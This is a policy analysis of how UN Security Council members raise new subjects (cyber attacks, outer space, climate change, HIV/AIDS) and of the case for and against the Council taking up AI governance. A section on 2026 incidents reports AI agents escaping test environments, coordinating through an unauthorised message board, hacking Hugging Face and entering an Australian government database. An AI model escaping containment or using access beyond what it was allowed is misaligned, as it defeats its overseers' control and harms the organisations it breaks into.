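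This drafting was tactful because it let the Council appear to support the Assembly's work. Several members wanted the Council to do more. The British minister argued that it must be ready to respond to malicious cyber activity just as it would to conventional threats, according to the United Nations' press account of the debate, *‘Explosive’ Growth of Digital Technologies Creating New Potential for Conflict*.

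Russia's ambassador gave two reasons for keeping the subject in the Assembly. Nebenzia argued in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at an open VTC of UNSC* that if all states face the same threats, all of them should discuss them as equals, and a few technologically advanced countries should not decide for the rest. He also accused some members of trying to get the Council to endorse their own reading of what the Assembly's groups had agreed, which he said they would then use to justify sanctions or even force.

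The first argument appeals to the many governments that rarely sit on the Council. The second has more to do with Russia's own position as the country that others most often accused. The two support each other, because Russia could defend its own interests by defending every other country's right to take part. The debate ended without a text.

The Republic of Korea tried again in 2024, with more preparation. In April it hosted an Arria-formula meeting with Japan and the United States, and it used ideas from that meeting in the concept note for its presidency in June. At the open debate on 20 June, its foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, proposed that the Council request a regular report on cyber threats, consider them in its existing work on sanctions, terrorism and non-proliferation, and call meetings about malicious cyber activity.

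South Korea's best argument was that the Council already had a stake in the matter. The Council had imposed sanctions on North Korea, and Cho cited the panel that monitored those sanctions, which had found that cyber theft and similar activity paid for 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes. Russia had ended the panel with a veto three months earlier.

Some states wanted the Council to go further and investigate particular attacks under Article 34. But Security Council Report explained before the debate that states disagreed about how serious an attack must be to warrant the Council's attention, and that they recognised how hard it is to establish who carried one out.

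Almost 70 speakers took part, and many favoured a larger role for the Council. Objections to that role no longer came mainly from Russia. Egypt's representative said that the Council should not act as a "legislative body" on matters that require all states to take part, and Brazil's also preferred the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet*. Cuba named the Assembly's working group as the right place. This debate also ended without a text.

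That November the United States, which was not president, requested a briefing on ransomware attacks against hospitals, and the United Kingdom scheduled it as president. Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Threats Posed by Ransomware Attacks against Hospitals”* (2024) lists five supporters of the request, including the United Kingdom. A country with allies on the Council can therefore get a meeting without holding the presidency itself. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, asked the Council to consider adopting resolutions on cybersecurity. Russia replied that the threat to international peace was unclear and that other bodies were already dealing with the subject, while China objected to the "hasty push" to hold the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Sector ‘Pose a Direct and Systemic Risk’*.

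The Assembly has now replaced its working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The Assembly therefore has a stronger claim to the subject than it did when Estonia held its debate.

### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. In February 2024 the White House said that Russia had a "troubling" anti-satellite capability that was not yet operational. American officials feared that it involved a nuclear device in orbit, which could disable satellites over a wide area.

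On 18 March the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, announced a joint US-Japanese draft resolution, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. Japan was president that month, but the negotiations lasted five weeks, and Malta held the presidency by the vote on 24 April. The Council voted under an existing agenda item, "Non-proliferation", so the sponsors did not need a new one.

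The resolution would have been the Council's first on outer space. It would have affirmed that the treaty's members must comply with the ban. It would also have called on all states to accept the need for verification and not to develop nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction for use in space. The call not to develop these weapons went somewhat beyond the treaty, which bans placing them in space but not developing them on the ground.

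Russia proposed an amendment to extend the text to all types of weapons. The Council's rules require members to vote on amendments first. The amendment failed, with seven votes in favour, seven against and one abstention. The Council then voted on the draft, which 65 states had co-sponsored. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *S/PV.9616* (2024), the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the United States had staged a "rogue show". Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space and said that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction would leave other countries free to put different weapons there. Thomas-Greenfield asked why a country that followed the rules would veto a resolution restating them. Her question was fair, but the veto does not prove that Russia was building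 the weapon. Russia may have rejected the additional wording or refused to accept a text aimed at it.

Russia then wrote its own draft, which combined the American and Japanese provisions on weapons of mass destruction with the wider ban from the defeated amendment. The Council voted on 20 May, when Mozambique was president, and again split seven to seven with one abstention. Algeria, China, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique, Russia and Sierra Leone voted in favour. France, Japan, Malta, the Republic of Korea, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Switzerland abstained (UN Geneva, 2024). The draft was two votes short, so it would have failed even if the three permanent members that opposed it had abstained.

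Before the vote, the Russian delegation said that Western votes against the draft would show that those countries wanted to be free to militarise space. The United States called the text a diversion and accused Russia of launching another likely anti-satellite weapon a few days earlier. American governments have also long objected that nobody could verify a ban on all weapons in space, because a satellite that can repair another can also damage it.

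Five elected members (Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone) voted for both drafts. They evidently had no objection to the Council dealing with outer space, or to either version of the ban. The United States and Russia stopped each other's drafts, although both accepted that the subject was fit for a Council resolution.

The General Assembly debated Russia's veto, as it has every veto since a 2022 reform. In December 2024 it adopted its own resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space, but the Council has still not adopted one.

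### Climate change

The United Kingdom brought climate change to the Council during its presidency in April 2007. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired an open debate on 17 April with more than fifty speakers. She argued that floods, drought and failing harvests would cause conflicts over land, water and food. Pacific island states, which risked losing their territory, supported her.

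China replied that the Council lacked both the expertise to deal with climate change and the broad membership needed for decisions on it. Pakistan objected on behalf of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, which saw climate change as a development issue and wanted the General Assembly to deal with it. The debate Britain had sought went ahead, but the Council did not adopt a text.

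In June 2009 the Pacific island states persuaded the General Assembly to adopt, by consensus, a resolution on the possible security implications of climate change. Governments that had said the issue belonged in the Assembly rather than the Council could hardly object. The Secretary-General then wrote a report on the subject.

Germany built on this during its July 2011 presidency by holding an open debate on 20 July and seeking a presidential statement. Russia initially opposed the statement, and Susan Rice, the US ambassador, called the Council's failure to agree "pathetic". The members reached a compromise by the end of the day. The Council said that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate certain existing threats to peace, but recognised that responsibility for climate policy lay with the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of elected states.

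In the statement, the Council also asked for the Secretary-General's reports to include information on the security effects of climate change when these effects drove a conflict or made a Council mandate harder to carry out. Members could now raise climate change in the Council's work on particular countries. In March 2017 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad region of Africa, which included climate change among the causes of instability there. Similar wording later appeared in resolutions on Somalia, Mali and other countries.

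Germany returned to the Council in 2019 and wanted a resolution on climate change in general. It prepared a draft for its presidency in July 2020, but dropped it because the United States, under President Trump, opposed it. Germany and nine other members instead set up an informal expert group on climate and security. There, diplomats from Council members meet UN officials to discuss how climate change affects a particular country, often one with a UN mission. The group is not an organ of the Council and cannot adopt anything, so its founders did not need a vote to create it.

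Ireland and Niger took over the drafting in 2021. *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), notes that their text focused more narrowly than Germany's on operations and actions with a Council mandate. It would still have required the Secretary-General to make climate risk a "central component" of conflict prevention and to report within two years on its security effects in countries on the Council's agenda. SIPRI judged the text's main purpose to be symbolic, with the sponsors wanting to establish the subject permanently, as resolution 1325 of 2000 had done for women, peace and security.

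Both sponsors used their presidencies to prepare for the vote. Ireland held a high-level debate on climate and security in September 2021, and Niger held one on terrorism and climate change on 9 December. Four days later, while Niger was still president, the Council voted on the draft. Twelve members voted in favour, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against, with Russia's vote counting as a veto. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, a majority of the UN's members.

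Russia argued that drawing a general link between climate and conflict would distract the Council from the real causes of particular wars. The New Arab's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat* reported that India saw climate change chiefly as a matter of economic development. India preferred the UN's climate negotiations, in which every state has a say.

Some supporters had doubts about forcing a vote. France voted in favour, but according to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, it had urged Ireland to avoid a showdown because it feared a veto would set back the Council's discussions of climate. Kenya and Vietnam also voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it.

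The veto did less damage than France feared. The expert group kept meeting, and the Council continued to mention climate change in resolutions on individual countries. Russia had voted for many such passages, including the one on Lake Chad, so it objected mainly to a general rule for all cases. Members can still raise the subject case by case, roughly as they could after Germany's statement in 2011.

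### HIV/AIDS

The United States held the presidency in January 2000, and its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, devoted the month to Africa. On 10 January he handed the chair to Vice-President Al Gore for a debate on AIDS. Gore told the members it was the first time the Council had discussed a health issue as a security threat. More than 40 speakers addressed the meeting over seven hours.

TIME's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reported that China and Russia refused to join in because they considered the Council the wrong forum. Both countries later made the same complaint about climate change and ransomware. It had less effect in this earlier case because of what the United States and its supporters did over the next six months.

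The January debate took place under the item "The situation in Africa" and covered orphans, teachers, health services and the economy. By July the subject had narrowed to HIV/AIDS and peacekeeping operations. Soldiers in UN missions could catch or spread the virus, and because the Council sends those missions, nobody could plausibly argue that the soldiers' health was another body's responsibility.

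The Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)* on 17 July 2000, when Jamaica was president. The Council expressed concern about the effect of HIV/AIDS on peacekeepers and encouraged states to consider voluntary testing and counselling for troops before sending them. It also said the pandemic might pose a risk to stability and security if unchecked, a much weaker statement than finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. Near its beginning, the resolution emphasises the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council.

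China and Russia voted for the resolution but apparently did not speak at that meeting. The UN's account lists every other Council member as a speaker (United Nations, 2000). The sponsors had not persuaded the two countries that AIDS belonged in the Council, but had made the text so modest that it was not worth a veto.

Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, credited Holbrooke with starting a process that "helped to break the worldwide silence on AIDS". Peter Piot, who ran the UN's AIDS programme, called the Council's work "enormously helpful". Both quotations come from International Information Programs, a publicity service of the US government, and both men had reasons to praise the effort generously. The Council did return to the subject, however, in June 2011, when it adopted a second resolution on HIV/AIDS on the initiative of Gabon, which then held the presidency.

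### Why HIV/AIDS got through

| | Cyber attacks | Outer space | Climate change | HIV/AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | Spain and Senegal informally, 2016; Estonia in an open debate, 2021 | United States and Japan, 2024 | United Kingdom, 2007 | United States, 2000 |
| Was that member president? | Senegal and Estonia were | Japan at the announcement, but not at the vote | Yes | Yes |
| Format | Arria-formula meetings, open debates, a briefing | Negotiated draft resolutions | Open debates, then a draft resolution | Open debate, then a resolution |
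| Main objection | The General Assembly already deals with it | The US-Japanese text targets Russia and omits other weapons | It is a matter of development, for bodies in which all states sit | The Council is the wrong forum |
| Result | No text from the debates | 13–1–1, vetoed; rival draft 7–7–1 | Presidential statement, 2011; draft resolution 12–2–1, vetoed, 2021 | Resolution 1308, adopted 15–0 |
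| What lasted | Occasional meetings | A General Assembly resolution | An informal expert group; wording in resolutions on particular countries | A second resolution in 2011 |

Holding the presidency was enough to get a debate on cyber attacks, climate change and AIDS, but it did not determine what followed. Russia vetoed Niger's draft resolution on climate change while Niger was president. The Council adopted the United States' resolution on AIDS while Jamaica was president, though AIDS also had other advantages as a topic.

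One was that the sponsors tied the disease to something the Council already ran. Most of the progress on climate change came the same way, through mandates for particular countries. The sanctions on North Korea offer a similar link for cybersecurity, but most of the debate has been about rules of behaviour for all states, which the General Assembly was already writing.

The resolution on AIDS also made few demands and acknowledged the role of other UN bodies. Germany's 2011 statement did the same and passed, even though any single member could have blocked it. Ireland and Niger sought a lasting change in how the UN prevents conflict, and their proposal failed although it had far more declared supporters. Once a permanent member objects, making the text more modest helps more than adding another fifty co-sponsors.

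The resolution on AIDS did not accuse any permanent member, whereas the draft on outer space and much of the discussion of cyber attacks followed American accusations against Russia. This difference probably mattered most, since the draft on outer space failed despite an existing treaty, an agenda item and thirteen votes in favour. Avoiding accusations against a permanent member is also the hardest condition for a sponsor to meet, because that member's conduct may be the reason for raising the subject.

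Finally, the United States was still on the Council in July to finish what it had begun in January. Estonia's term ended six months after its debate on cyber attacks, and Germany left at the end of 2020, soon after helping to found the expert group on climate. An elected member needs another member to take over its theme when its term ends, as Ireland and Niger did for Germany.

The argument so far rests on one success, in 2000. The permanent members got on better then than they have since, which may partly explain it. But in September 2014, months after Russia had annexed Crimea, the Council unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The United States again held the Council's presidency, and no permanent member stood to lose from helping to stop the disease.

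## The case for and against the Council dealing with AI

International rules on AI could seriously harm the interests of two permanent members, the United States and China, because their companies build the leading systems. Other UN bodies already work on AI, so a government that wants the Council to deal with it has to explain what the Council would add.

### What the other UN bodies can do

Only the Council can oblige a state to do something about AI that the state has not agreed to. The other bodies recommend, study or discuss:

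| Body | Who takes part | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members, with one vote each and no veto | Recommend rules, ask for reports, set up other bodies |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Assess the evidence and report once a year |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other interested groups | Discuss the panel's report and look for common ground, once a year |
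| Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, by consensus | Propose rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control |

The Assembly handles military AI in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In November 2024 the committee approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

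The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had drafted the text, and the full Assembly adopted it that December. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI. It also asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. In his report, Guterres recommended that states start a dedicated process on military AI that is open to all states.

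Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue at a UN summit in September 2024. They took eleven months to settle the terms, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. Speaking for the European Union, Denmark said the outcome showed that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

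The consensus lasted fifteen months. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and development, approved a Russian draft about supporting the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) relays. The Russian state outlet Sputnik gives 42 abstentions in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The higher number fits better with two other votes at the meeting, in which 183 and 184 states took part, because it brings the total to 183.

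The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and excludes military uses. Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to the Russian news site 72News. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The 57 governments that voted against the draft were therefore objecting to Russia's attempt to steer the panel and the dialogue, not to the bodies themselves, which most of these governments had helped to create. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

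The Geneva group has existed since 2016 and works by consensus, so any party to the convention can hold it up. In September 2025 Guterres asked for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons within a year, but treaty negotiations did not open. In November 2026 governments put off the discussion of regulating AI-based weapons until 2028, 72News reported, citing the newspaper *Vzglyad*.

### How governments' positions have moved since 2023

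The United States has changed its position the most. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that December it brought AI to the Council during its presidency. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He said talks in the Council and elsewhere must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

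Kratsios did not object to the meeting. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue and told other governments to regulate AI for their own people, as Congress would for Americans. US policy changed when a new president took office in January 2025, so a later president could change it back.

Russia has consistently argued against the Council dealing with AI, but its reasons have changed. At the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, its delegate doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and pointed to experts already working on it elsewhere. By 2025 Russia was warning the Council against pre-empting the Geneva group and the Assembly's cyber talks, according to Security Council Report. In September 2026 Russia's mission said that Western countries are overrepresented on the Council and would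 use it to lock in their lead in AI, at the expense of forums open to everyone, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. Russia's deputy ambassador added that each state should decide on its own controls.

China told the Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. It still favours regulation, mainly through the UN, but now also promotes its own organisation. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, invited other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental body for AI, according to a Xinhua report in Chinese. China seems comfortable discussing AI in the Council, among other places, but has not asked it to make rules.

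The United Kingdom called the 2023 meeting and has consistently wanted the Council involved, but its emphasis has changed. In September 2025 its minister told the Council there was "only one way forward", which was resilience, meaning that societies should learn to use AI safely (UK Government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025)). A year later Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, put safety testing first and resilience third, and said that governments could not leave companies to their own devices (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

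Guterres has scaled back his institutional ambitions for AI even as his warnings have grown stronger. In 2023 he welcomed calls for a new UN entity modelled on bodies such as the IAEA. Two years later he asked governments to support a panel with no inspection powers. Days before the Assembly's 2026 session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

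### Primary responsibility and the AI agents of 2026

Supporters of a Council role base their case on the Charter, which gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Before the September 2026 meeting, a European diplomat said that AI systems escaping control in ways that affect states' security fall "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. France also argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge.

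By then the supporters could point to real incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the company's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel described the case in a brief when the Assembly's session opened. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

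These incidents count against a Council role as much as for it. Neither came close to war. In the attack on Hugging Face, one private company's software broke into another private company, which American police and courts can deal with. The Australian case crossed a border, but Australia can raise it with Washington directly.

The European diplomat was worried that algorithms would interact with one another until they started a war, which has not happened yet. It is also easy to imagine a more ordinary case in which an American company's AI agents disable a power station in a country on bad terms with the United States, and the country's government has a few hours to decide whether this was an accident. The Council has a reasonable claim to deal with that situation, because the danger lies in how one state reacts to another.

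Skeptics doubt that AI in general can be a "threat to the peace", the finding the Council must make before it can impose binding measures. The Council declared an Ebola outbreak a threat in 2014, so the lack of a hostile government is not a serious obstacle. But Ebola was one outbreak in one region, and resolution 1540 concerned weapons that most states had already renounced, while AI is a general technology that hospitals, banks and schools use every day. A finding that all AI threatens peace would be hard to defend and would give no guidance on what to do. The Council could much more plausibly make the finding about a particular incident or use, such as AI-assisted work on a biological weapon.

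### Binding power and the veto

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for licensing of the most advanced AI systems when he briefed the Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing is one measure that might need the Council, because if only some countries require a licence, a developer can move to one that doesn't. A treaty would leave the same gap, since states can refuse to join it, whereas a binding Council decision would apply to every UN member at once.

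However, the United States and China can each veto such a decision, and licensing would matter most for their companies. The Council could more easily impose licensing on countries with no leading developers, where it would do the least good. Kratsios's speech leaves little doubt that the United States would vote against a licensing requirement for its own companies, at least for now.

Article 27 of the Charter gives defenders of the Council a partial answer. When the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers investigations and peaceful settlement, a member that is party to a dispute must abstain. If Australia brought a dispute with the United States over a break-in by an American company's agents, the United States would in principle have no vote on whether to investigate. But members have largely ignored this rule for decades, and they can avoid it by calling the matter a "situation"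 rather than a dispute. The rule also does not apply to sanctions.

A better defence of the veto is that the AI powers would probably not join a body that could make binding decisions if other members could outvote them. The Soviet Union took this position in 1946. The argument explains why the United States and China accept the Council's authority, but it gives no reason to think that they would use that authority on themselves.

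### Speed

The Council can legislate in days when it wants to, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Governments took almost a year to agree on the terms of a panel that only writes reports, and the Geneva talks are even slower. If an AI disaster led the permanent members to want a common rule, no other UN body could make one nearly as quickly.

The Council is slow to act before a disaster. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, notes that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and must now handle threats that move "at the speed of algorithms". According to EconoTimes, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the Council in November 2026 that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours. Diplomats can't do anything useful about an attack in that time, so engineers and national agencies have to stop it.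 The Council's speed helps only when it makes rules after a shock, and many governments resented the hurried rules in resolutions 1373 and 1540.

### The AI powers in the room, and their other channel

China and the United States both have permanent seats, so neither can easily ignore a Council meeting on AI. In September 2026, both sent speakers, and the other members could question them in front of Bengio and the heads of three AI companies. A coalition of like-minded states can't offer that, because it would leave out China, the United States or both.

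But the United States and China have a more private alternative to the Council. Before President Trump and President Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Council's meeting, their officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI. China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange would take place no later than November.

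This channel is clearly better than the Council for the most dangerous case, in which one country mistakes the other's runaway system for an attack. It has only two parties, who can share embarrassing information without an audience, and neither has to accept outside supervision of its companies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. Kratsios could reject global governance on Wednesday and his president could make a deal with China on Thursday without contradiction.

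Every other country is outside the channel. Australia would have no seat in it if another American AI agent got into its databases, and neither would a country whose hospitals a Chinese system disabled. Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council, even if it isn't a Council member. The Council could be most useful to these countries, even if all they got was a public explanation from the developer's government.

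The G20, a group of large economies, is another competitor to the Council, alongside the US-China channel. Miliband told the Council that the United Kingdom would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. In the same speech, Britain was arguing for the Council's involvement while planning to do much of the detailed work elsewhere.

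### Countries without a seat, and the development question

One objection to the Council dealing with AI is that its fifteen members decide for all 193 UN member states, and no African, Latin American or Arab state has a permanent seat. This objection is stronger for AI than for a particular war, because rules on AI would affect every country's economy. When the General Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI in 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, demanded the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. Cuba made a similar point in the Second Committee in November 2026.

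India's votes suggest that it agrees. In 2021 it opposed the climate draft because it preferred talks that include all states, and in 2026 it supported Russia's text on the panel and the dialogue.

Open debates are only a partial remedy, because states outside the Council still can't vote. The elected members have more leverage. Seven abstentions stop a resolution, so a sponsor needs support from developing countries on the Council. Those countries could reasonably make their support conditional on consultations with the rest of the UN, which the sponsors of resolution 1540 held only late in their negotiations.

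Many governments also think the Council would turn a development question into a security question. Security Council Report noted that African members of the Council were particularly vocal about the digital divide in 2025. For a country with few data centres, lack of access to AI is a more immediate problem than loss of control over it. Fu Cong appealed to such countries in September 2026 when he said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad reported that in November he warned the Council against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers.

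This worry has a basis in experience. Governments that see a technology as dangerous restrict its export, and the countries with the lowest priority for supplies suffer first. China has an interest in raising the worry because American export controls on chips are aimed at it, but that doesn't make the worry wrong.

The best reply is that development and security questions can go to different bodies, provided the Council keeps to security. It has not always done so. In September 2025 the computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Council that AI should be smaller and cheaper to build, and that current models serve many languages badly (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Both points are sensible, but the Council has no useful power over either problem, and a debate that strays this far from security gives the critics their best evidence. A narrow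 security text also need not be against poor countries' interests, because their weaker defences give them more to fear than rich countries from a pathogen or an attack on a power grid.

Zambia abstained on Russia's draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Every state has a right to attend the Assembly's forums, but some can't afford to send anyone who knows the subject, so the forums aren't automatically more representative than the Council.

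### Duplication and expertise

Russia has been the most persistent in objecting that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere, but in 2025 some other members also preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums. The same objection helped prevent the Council's cybersecurity debates from producing a text. The strength of the objection depends on which AI risk the Council takes up.

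The case against Council involvement is fairly strong for the safety of civilian AI systems, because a general Council debate would mainly add prestige to discussions already happening elsewhere. The scientific panel has already written about agents that act against their instructions, and every government can discuss the findings in the Global Dialogue.

The argument that other UN bodies already deal with AI is much weaker for military AI. The Russian draft on the panel and the dialogue left out military uses, and the Geneva group covers only lethal autonomous weapons and has put off regulation until 2028. The Assembly's 2024 resolution asked for a report. Other military uses, such as systems that recommend targets to a human officer, therefore have no negotiating forum at the UN.

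Russia's record makes its argument less convincing. It voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI, and its ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional limits on the technology, according to 72News. A government that wanted the specialised forums to succeed would be unlikely to take both positions. Other members can object to duplication in good faith, but Russia's objection looks more like a way to avoid rules in any forum.

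The Council also lacks expertise, and diplomats can't judge from a briefing whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. Bengio's appearance suggests how the Council could get help, since the panel includes 40 experts whom governments have reason to trust more than they trust companies. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory. The people who test the leading models work for the developers or for a few national bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 give other members good reason not to rely on evidence from one or two governments.

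### Which of Amodei's requests need the Council

Amodei asked the Council for international cooperation in three areas, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). One was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Another was evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what the most advanced models can do. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that he asked for common testing standards and an international mechanism for reporting serious safety incidents.

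The Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already largely ban AI-designed biological weapons. The Council could usefully add duties for AI developers, and it is the only body that could impose these on all states at once. If governments only want to state jointly that the existing ban covers AI, the convention's members can do that themselves.

Shared tests need agreement among the people who run them, and the Council cannot help write the tests. The British government said in September 2026 that the leading AI companies had already committed to letting governments see what they are doing.

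Verification is harder because it matters most when governments don't trust one another. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states would need new technical ways to check each other's AI work, as they had for nuclear weapons, and that researchers were developing these in software and hardware. Until such tools work, the Council will have little to enforce. Even then, states will have to agree to let inspectors use them, and the Council can't force a permanent member to agree.

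Incident reporting needs the Council least. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments worked through the IAEA to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which was ready for signature by September. They did not need a Council resolution, since every country near a reactor could see the benefit. Altman and Bengio also asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents, so companies and scientists apparently agree on it. The first task is to define an incident, which experts can do without diplomats.

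Most of what Amodei wanted from governments does not depend on the Council's legal powers, but the compulsory duties for developers do. Those duties are also the part his own government is most likely to veto.

### Enforcing another body's findings

Some of these objections would lose their force if the Council left the technical work to another body and stepped in only when that body reported a serious violation, as it has done with the IAEA on nuclear weapons. The other body would provide the expertise, all states could have a say in the rules, and the Council would provide the enforcement power that the other body lacks.

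No body yet exists that could give the Council findings on AI to enforce. The scientific panel can report on risks, but it has no rules to apply and no inspectors to send. The United States would be unlikely to choose China's organisation in Shanghai, and Kratsios told the Council that the world does not need "a global regulator". Russia wants each state to set its own controls. China, Russia and the United States would therefore have to change their minds or accept somebody else's institution before the Council had any findings to enforce, and any permanent member could still veto enforcement.

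A weaker form is possible today without a new treaty. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that may threaten international peace. The panel could alert the Secretary-General to an incident, and the Secretary-General could decide whether it was serious enough to pass on. This would give the Council a reason to meet regardless of which country holds the presidency, though it would not make anyone act.

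### Only the narrow risks

A different compromise is to limit the Council to a few dangers that are plainly about peace and security. Biological weapons are one candidate, though they raise the difficulties over developers' duties already described. The control of nuclear weapons is another, and here the Council's outdated membership is an advantage, because the five permanent members are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. An agreement that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon would mostly be among those five.

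Four of the Council's five permanent members have already endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain it in 2022, and President Biden and President Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Guterres called for it again in the Council in 2025. A Council text on this principle would not affect civilian AI, developing countries' access to technology or any company's products, and it would not duplicate other work, because no specialised forum is negotiating such a text.

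A presidential statement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons would be a modest achievement, since nobody could inspect another country's nuclear command system to check. The wording would matter, because a human who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation may not be in control in any useful sense. The statement would need the agreement of all fifteen members, including Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and sat on the Council in 2026. Russia would be the hardest to persuade because it opposes further limits on military AI. But the statement would cover Russia's own nuclear weapons, and it presumably doesn't want to give a machine control of them.

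## How a presidency selects and schedules an AI meeting

Any Council text on AI, even a modest one about nuclear weapons, depends on a president giving the subject one of the month's meetings. Presidents plan their month using Note 507, which sets out the members' agreed working methods. The current version, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), replaced one from 2017. A working group of the members spent 2024 revising the note, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Adoption of Revised Presidential Note 507* (2024). By its own description, the note is guidance, and much of it only "encourages" the president to take certain steps, so a president who ignores those parts breaks no rule.

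### Working out whose turn it is

A government can usually work out well ahead which month it will preside, because the General Assembly elects five members each June for terms starting in January, and the presidency rotates in alphabetical order. Austria, for example, won its seat on 3 June 2026 and could calculate the same day that it would preside in July 2027. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Election of Non-permanent Members of Security Council* lists the other winners as Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe. The five new members replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

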